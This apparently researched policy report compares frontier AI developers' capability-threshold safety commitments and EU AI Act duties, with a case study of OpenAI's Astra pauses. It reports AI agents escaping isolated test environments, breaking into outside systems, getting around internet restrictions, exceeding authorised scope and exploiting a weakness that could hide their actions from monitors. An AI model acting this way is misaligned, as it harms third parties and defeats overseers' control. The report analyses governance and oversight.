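Each policy consists mainly of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability, the developer must have stated protections in place, usually before it releases the model. For example, if a model can help a novice produce a known pathogen, the developer must first have filters that block dangerous requests and security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model. The developer doesn't have to predict when a model will reach the capability, and it can work without the extra protections until then. People who disagree about how close the danger is can accept the same rule, because those who think the danger is far off should expect the rule to require little extra work.

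Such a commitment also has to cover the case in which a developer reaches the capability before its protections are ready. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement adequate protections before reaching the next level. Anthropic called its safeguard tiers AI Safety Levels, or ASLs.

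The first policy also required Anthropic to design its tests to give warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more operations) short of the threshold. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) records that by October 2024 it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. The second version dropped the sixfold figure and required a reasoned case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

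Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required ASL-3 protections for a model able to copy itself and survive without human help. The October 2024 version required only more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards for such a model, because Anthropic had decided that the capability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify ASL-3.

### Three policies on biological and chemical weapons

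Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the lower one when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and use it. It reaches the higher one when it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

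At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include separate AI systems (classifiers) that screen conversations for dangerous content, access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security for the model's weights. At the higher threshold, it promises to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and to share specific threats with policymakers. It also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry at that threshold, but does not promise to meet it on its own. Under that standard, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or steal its weights, which would probably take security at level 4 of a five-level scale from the research institute RAND.

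Anthropic has no fixed test for whether a model has reached either threshold. Its specialists write a risk assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose directors. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make the danger unavoidable, the board and the trust must also approve going ahead.

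The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or can carry out the whole process of making one without human intervention. OpenAI uses automated tests to flag models that may have crossed a threshold and examines those models in closer studies, with outside experts where needed.

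Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes recommendations, but management has the final say, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an AI safety forum, objects that the company did not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide and had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI's interim policy was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

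The first OpenAI framework had four levels. The post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* acknowledges that Low and Medium had no practical effect, since every model was at least Low and OpenAI considered Medium models safe to release. But it describes their removal as a loss, because they had helped people track how far each model had come. Levels that carry little burden can be similarly useful in a schedule of duties, provided each one triggers something small, such as a notice or an extra test.

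The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, comes closest to the warning threshold described at the start of this report. Its main thresholds are called critical capability levels. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. The framework also sets an alert threshold below each level, which a model reaches when "early warning" tests indicate that it may reach the critical level before the company tests again. The gap between the two thresholds is therefore roughly the progress Google DeepMind expects between rounds of tests, so less frequent testing requires a wider gap.

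When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which its internal governance bodies review. If the model has reached the critical level, those bodies must also accept a safety case before general release. A safety case is a structured argument that the protections keep the risk acceptably low.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3 |
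|---|---|---|---|
| First threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help to novices, compared with 2021 tools | Alert threshold, then critical level: enough help to add to expected severe harm |
| Higher threshold | Replaces scarce experts in developing new weapons | Critical: new agents, or the whole process without humans | None for these weapons |
| Deciding evidence | Risk assessment, with no fixed test | Automated tests, then closer study | Early-warning tests, then assessment of proximity |
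| Protections | ASL-3, over more uses at the higher threshold | High: before release. Critical: also during development | Response plan at the alert, safety case and security controls at the critical level |
| Who declares | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| Who outside hears | The public, through Risk Reports every three to six months | The public, through findings published with major releases | Government, as an aim, if a model poses a material unmitigated risk to public safety |

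All of these triggers are at the developer's discretion. OpenAI words its halt at Critical as a firm rule, but even that halt begins only once the company has rated the model Critical. The duties to inform outsiders are also weak. Until 2026 Anthropic promised in its policy to notify a US government body when a model needed more than ASL-2 protections, but version 3.4 contains no such promise. It does require Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model whose risks it has analysed publicly.

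### Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer clearly rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as it had done for every earlier model, though it hadn't concluded that Opus 4 had crossed it. In one trial, people drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model's help as people who had only the internet. Anthropic tightened security around the model's weights and added classifiers aimed narrowly at such weapons. It called the step precautionary and provisional.

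OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a web browser and other software. The company treated it as High capability in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It first took the same precaution in cybersecurity in February 2026, with the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Six months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied the same reasoning to the company's top level, announcing that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities in its upcoming model Astra.

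Google's alerts work slightly differently because its framework provides for them in advance. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level but a successor might within months, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up work on protections. Later that year, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company added protections for that risk.

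In the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, the developer reversed the burden of proof. Showing that a model enables a novice to make a weapon takes long trials with human participants, and the developer may release a stronger model before the results arrive. Developers could easily show that early models clearly lacked this ability, because those models failed simple tests. Once models passed the tests, the companies could neither establish the ability nor rule it out, and they chose to apply the protections. This in effect creates a warning threshold below the official one, though nobody has said in advance where it lies.

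These precautions were relatively easy to take because the developers had protections ready or nearly ready and still released each model with them in place. Acting on a mere possibility is much harder when the duty is to stop a release or a training run. It is also unclear how a precautionary duty ends. Anthropic's provisional step of May 2025 has become a lasting commitment, since the company promises in its current policy to maintain protections at least as strong.

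A threshold for AI research carried out by AI was harder to apply. Under the policy in force in early 2026, if a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked. It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it did much of the work the threshold would have required without declaring it crossed.

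### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version separates the company's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

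Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company also pointed to the speed of AI development and the lack of federal consensus on regulation. The company had hoped that policies like its own would become industry standards or inform laws, but said this had only partly happened.

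The remaining promise depends on competitors and applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match their overall level of protection. It does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor. A pause would hurt the company most in that case, and outsiders would probably most want a binding promise there. Anthropic added a clarification in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

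Other developers made their safeguards conditional on competitors' actions before Anthropic did. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its own protections stronger. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's change was the largest because it had made the clearest promise to stop.

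In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with openly withdrawing its commitment to slow down or stop before breaking it in practice. He argues that people had nonetheless relied on the promise, and that withdrawing it makes trust and coordination harder among developers and between developers and governments. In a second post with the same title, he finds little in the new policy that could bind Anthropic, since the company can change it at any time: "This is a plan of action, not a set of commitments." He also cites the analyst Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic fails to follow its own industry recommendations even while it leads, voluntary self-governance has largely failed. The withdrawn commitment was still on a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* in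 October 2026.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite posted on the day of its release, replies that the promise was never as firm as people thought. Anthropic could always revise its policy, and the text specifically warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The defence is fair about the wording, but it also supports the critics' broader point that rivals and governments can't rely on a duty that a company can withdraw once competition makes it burdensome.

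Anthropic's chief executive has since restated the promise in a looser form that leaves the decision to stop entirely to the company's judgement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely.

### A threshold met by forecast

The threshold for automated AI research soon tested the new policy. Anthropic reaches this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as both the rate they would have without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. In the second case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling,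 and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. At double the rate, a year would bring two such gains, which multiply to an 81-fold gain. This is much harder to achieve than doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling research inputs doesn't necessarily double the results.

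Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July change excluded cases where overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic argued that such a trend might continue rather than accelerate, and admitted that the threshold had been difficult to put into measurable terms. The reasoning is plausible, but the company was also adjusting the threshold while approaching it.

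On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic wrote that it had made the determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A safety report it had published one day earlier concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the report concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the company's future progress.

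A forecast avoids the delay that weakened the capital rule for banks. By the time test results show that progress has accelerated, the research behind the acceleration is already finished, and Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic had also withheld forecasts for future models from the public version of an outside assessment, saying that confidential details could speed up other developers.

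The declaration does not by itself trigger a hold or a pause. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, including by the models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and externally reviewed progress reports. Some further duties, including the conditional promises to delay, apply only if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model. Because the determination rests on unnamed future models, it is unclear when those duties begin, and the company said it was still evaluating the implications. In the same month, it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes as a voluntary move to a higher safety standard.

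### Capability as a stand-in for risk

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. The risk of harm also depends on what the model tends to do, who can use it, how well the safeguards work, and what those users could do without it. Critics of if-then commitments therefore object that capability is only a rough proxy for risk.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner recounts that METR calculated from the unredacted report that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers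 at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR employee who took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published findings that the threshold had been crossed. The measure is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mark a real change in danger.

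Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise bases its argument for low risk on much more than capability. On misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but also that the expected harm from their known faults is low and that its safeguards would probably limit a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers.

Capability levels can also understate risk. One of Calvin's complaints is that Anthropic told Congress that misconfiguration best explained incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, an account the company later walked back. To the extent that this account was right, a set-up error let an existing ability cause harm without the model crossing any new threshold. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this, since its threshold for misaligned systems includes how heavily people rely on a system and how much access it has to sensitive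 assets.

AI still lacks a direct measure of risk. Such a measure would require estimates of attackers' intentions and of rare disasters, for which there is little data, and it would give the developer more room to reach a convenient conclusion. The 2026 rewrite moved in this direction by replacing lists of required controls for future capability levels with a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, and Anthropic concedes that developers' ideas of a good risk assessment may differ greatly. A capability threshold is cruder but easier to check, so it is well suited to triggering a duty such as closer testing or outside review. Deciding whether a release or a training run must stop requires the fuller assessment. Anthropic says in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding versions of the same protections,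 but version 3.4 includes no such thresholds.

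## GPT-6 Astra: what a developer did when its own highest threshold was reached

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide how far to restrict work on GPT-6 Astra, a model that might have reached Critical, the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework. Between July and October OpenAI paused training twice in response to incidents, restarted it both times, released Astra, and held back the next version. The framework required only some of these steps, and OpenAI was still writing many of its new security requirements during the pauses.

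OpenAI made all of these decisions itself. Management has the final say, and a board committee oversees its decisions. In its statements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, the company doesn't mention what its Safety Advisory Group recommended.

### The July incident and the first pause

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not among the models involved, which were running without their usual safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

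After discovering on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The pause included part of Astra's training.

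In the terms used here, this was a partial pause. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI stressed that it had not stopped all research, training or customer products, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The framework's capability levels did not require the pause, since OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. OpenAI later said it had acted on a general commitment to slow or stop work on systems it cannot adequately safeguard. It announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended, so outsiders had no chance to ask beforehand what would end it.

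### Astra reaches the Critical level

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It told the public the next day. A model has Critical cyber capabilities if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

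OpenAI stopped all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. The package combined public notification, enhanced testing, a promise of outside testing and a partial pause. On a strict reading, the framework did not yet require any of this, because its duties at Critical begin when a model reaches that level, and OpenAI had only failed to rule out that Astra had. Each paused activity could resume once it met the new requirements, but eleven days later a significant number still had not met them.

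OpenAI also adopted a rule that comes close to an automatic trigger. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages staff when it identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. Most developers' policies instead let work continue unless someone has a reason to stop it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the models it covers.

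The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for a future version of Astra, stayed on hold for longer. On 18 August OpenAI said it first wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended and its safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August and told the public four days later, saying the new safety and security requirements were now in place. It did not say how much evidence it had required or whether anyone outside the company had checked it.

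OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The model had a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of the material was in the training data. It therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, the model also defeated the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It is a matter of judgement whether success against these targets shows an ability to attack "many" critical systems, and OpenAI chose the more cautious answer.

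### A release in stages

OpenAI announced in the same document that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The rollout began two days later with selected customers, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI limited the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people defending computer systems.

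In effect, OpenAI withheld some of the model's capabilities while selling the rest. The framework required adequate safeguards before release but let OpenAI choose their form. The company set no date or measurable condition for widening access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could also slow or stop ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

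### The September pause and how it ended

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would not resume training the model involved. It then paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports.

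OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that agents searching US government websites during the summer had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI had warned the agencies involved. In its own report, OpenAI attributes the pause to the agent that reached the chatbot, although the timing suggested that the government website incidents had caused it. The company admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not access the live internet. If the models concerned were Critical, the framework arguably required at least part of this pause, because safeguards have to keep the risk sufficiently low during development too.

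Before resuming training, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out further red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break its own defences. The teams of AI agents it used for this found ways to escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. Almost every service with a remaining outside connection had a weakness that gave them some access. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It restarted training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the incident, so the wider pause may have been shorter.

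OpenAI resumed training, but without any live internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate. This duty is narrower than the pause and has no set end date. In its November call for limits on superintelligence, OpenAI wrote that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it had not known whether other developers were applying comparable standards.

OpenAI alone judged that its conditions had been met. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses in the company's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations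 had not verified the repairs.

During the pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter condition for future training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

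On the same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the new version was at least as capable as Astra, the framework left OpenAI little choice but to hold it, since a Critical model needs safeguards against unauthorised actions before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI sets those standards, so it also decides when the hold ends.

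### How soon outsiders knew

| Event | Date | Public statement by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause | Began in July | 18 August |
| Finding that Critical could not be ruled out | 6 August | 7 August |
| Restart of the largest run | 28 August | 1 September |
| Agent reaches the internet during training | 20 September | 25 September |
| Training resumes after the second pause | 1 October | 23 October |

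OpenAI reported its finding about Astra within a day but took three weeks to disclose that training had resumed after the September pause. By then, anyone who doubted that the company had met its conditions could only object to training already under way.

OpenAI was slower to disclose some other incidents. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident. The company acknowledged others, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public. In mid-September it introduced a framework for regular reports on unexpected behaviour, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations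 about unauthorised activity by its agents. Incidents, rather than capability ratings, triggered both of OpenAI's pauses. A schedule with incident thresholds would therefore need rules for reporting incidents, or the developer could delay its duties by keeping an incident quiet.

### Whether the release met the framework

The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Until OpenAI had specified such safeguards, its policy was to halt development.

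OpenAI's case for release addressed both misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model itself. On misuse, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers and closer monitoring of high-risk users were meant to catch what the model let through. On unauthorised actions, OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with tasks so hard that a model might attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI added that the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

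These figures show that Astra was better protected than its predecessor, but OpenAI had never said what figure would be sufficient. The forum critique of the 2025 framework had already pointed out this gap. Management could find that the release met the requirement, and outsiders had no standard for proving it wrong.

OpenAI declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient on the same day, four days after restarting its largest run, so the interim halt never applied while Astra was officially Critical. OpenAI had by then been restricting work on the model for more than three weeks, so it would be unfair to call this evasion. But the timing shows that if a developer decides when a threshold is reached, it can also decide whether the attached duty ever takes effect.

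Independent evidence was limited and came late. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported on 28 September that the UK AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and found that it attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had. OpenAI's own tests used a different set-up, so both results can be right, but the institute's finding makes the zero in OpenAI's results harder to rely on. Critics also question how independent the outside reviews are. A reader commenting on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the Hugging Face incident, objected that OpenAI could redact the report and withdraw the reviewers' access in future.

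OpenAI's published evidence on misuse by customers reasonably supports a limited release. Its claim to have made development safe enough has held up less well. Just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new requirements, an agent in training reached the internet, and the red-teaming that followed found many more openings. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but not stopping.

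The framework has no level above Critical and lists no capability that OpenAI promises never to develop. In this report's terms, Critical is a warning threshold with no red line above it. A more dangerous successor to Astra would trigger no further duties unless OpenAI added them. The company was already rewriting the framework in August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that its models were then approaching or reaching critical thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

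## Duties written into law: the EU AI Act and US state statutes

Under the EU AI Act, the first legal duties for a developer that sells a powerful model in the European Union apply automatically once training reaches a set amount of computing power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand information from the developer, test the model, take it off the EU market and impose fines. The Act has no fixed steps between the first threshold and those powers, and the Commission has so far relied mostly on requests for information, the mildest of them. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on the most advanced models, and these laws mainly require disclosure.

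### Systemic risk above 10^25 operations

The Act's rules on general-purpose models cover models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The company that puts such a model on the EU market is its provider. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which are broadly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass that figure in about two weeks.

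The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The second date matters more in practice. It exists because developers plan large training runs and allocate the computing power in advance, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. A provider can therefore owe a notification before training begins.

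With its notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception whose specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Its guidance lists tested capabilities, the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only for new and objective reasons. Models covered by the compute presumption have no comparable way to lose the classification later, because the amount of compute already used in training never decreases. They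 stay classified unless the Commission accepts the provider's rebuttal or changes the threshold.

### Four duties and a voluntary code

Article 55 imposes four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure; and report serious incidents without undue delay. All four apply at once, and the Act itself sets no second threshold that adds more. The provider of a model trained with just over 10^25 operations therefore has the same duties as the provider of one like GPT-6 Astra, although the more dangerous model needs stronger measures to comply.

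The steps come from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes.

Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a date, a stage of training or an expansion of access.

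When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin for possible errors in its tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that might fail. If a model scores just below a tier in a two-week test, and past models have usually scored higher once users found better ways to prompt them, the provider should not treat the result as comfortably below the tier. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate but does not specify its size.

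A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model. The Code contains something like a hold and a pause, but the provider decides when they apply, as it does under the companies' own policies. Under the Code, however, the provider must send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and officials can question its reasoning.

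The Code is more exact about incidents. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm, and runs from the moment the provider becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for certain breaches of fundamental rights

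The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. These duties are triggered automatically, but a provider can still delay reporting by disputing that an event was a serious incident. OpenAI's position that its agents' takeover of a German wiki was not a security incident shows how such a dispute could arise.

### Who can escalate

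A provider can tighten its own safeguards at any time. Outside the company, the Commission can act, and a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, can issue a qualified alert. The panel may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but nobody has classified it that way. The alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not oblige it to.

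The first of those powers is the request for information under Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such a request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert. It may demand access to the model and its source code for these evaluations.

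Article 93 contains the strongest measures. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments offered there binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

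### One model, from notification to restriction

The hypothetical company has signed the Code and plans to train a model for 90 days on the cluster described above, using about 6 × 10^25 operations.

| Date | What happens | Automatic or discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The company settles its training plan and knows that the run will exceed 10^25 operations | Automatic: presumption of systemic risk and duty to notify |
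| 15 March | The notification is due. The company argues that its model is an exception | Automatic deadline, but the company chooses whether to argue |
| May | The Commission finds the arguments weak and rejects them | The Commission judges the arguments, then must reject them |
| 1 September | The company releases the model in the EU | Automatic: by now all four duties apply |
| 10 October | The company learns that its model carried out a serious cyberattack | Automatic: first report due by 15 October under the Code |
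| November | The scientific panel issues a qualified alert | Discretionary |
| December | The Commission requests information | Discretionary |
| February 2028 | The Commission evaluates the model and finds that the safeguards fail | Discretionary |
| April | The Commission asks the company to restrict the model | Discretionary |

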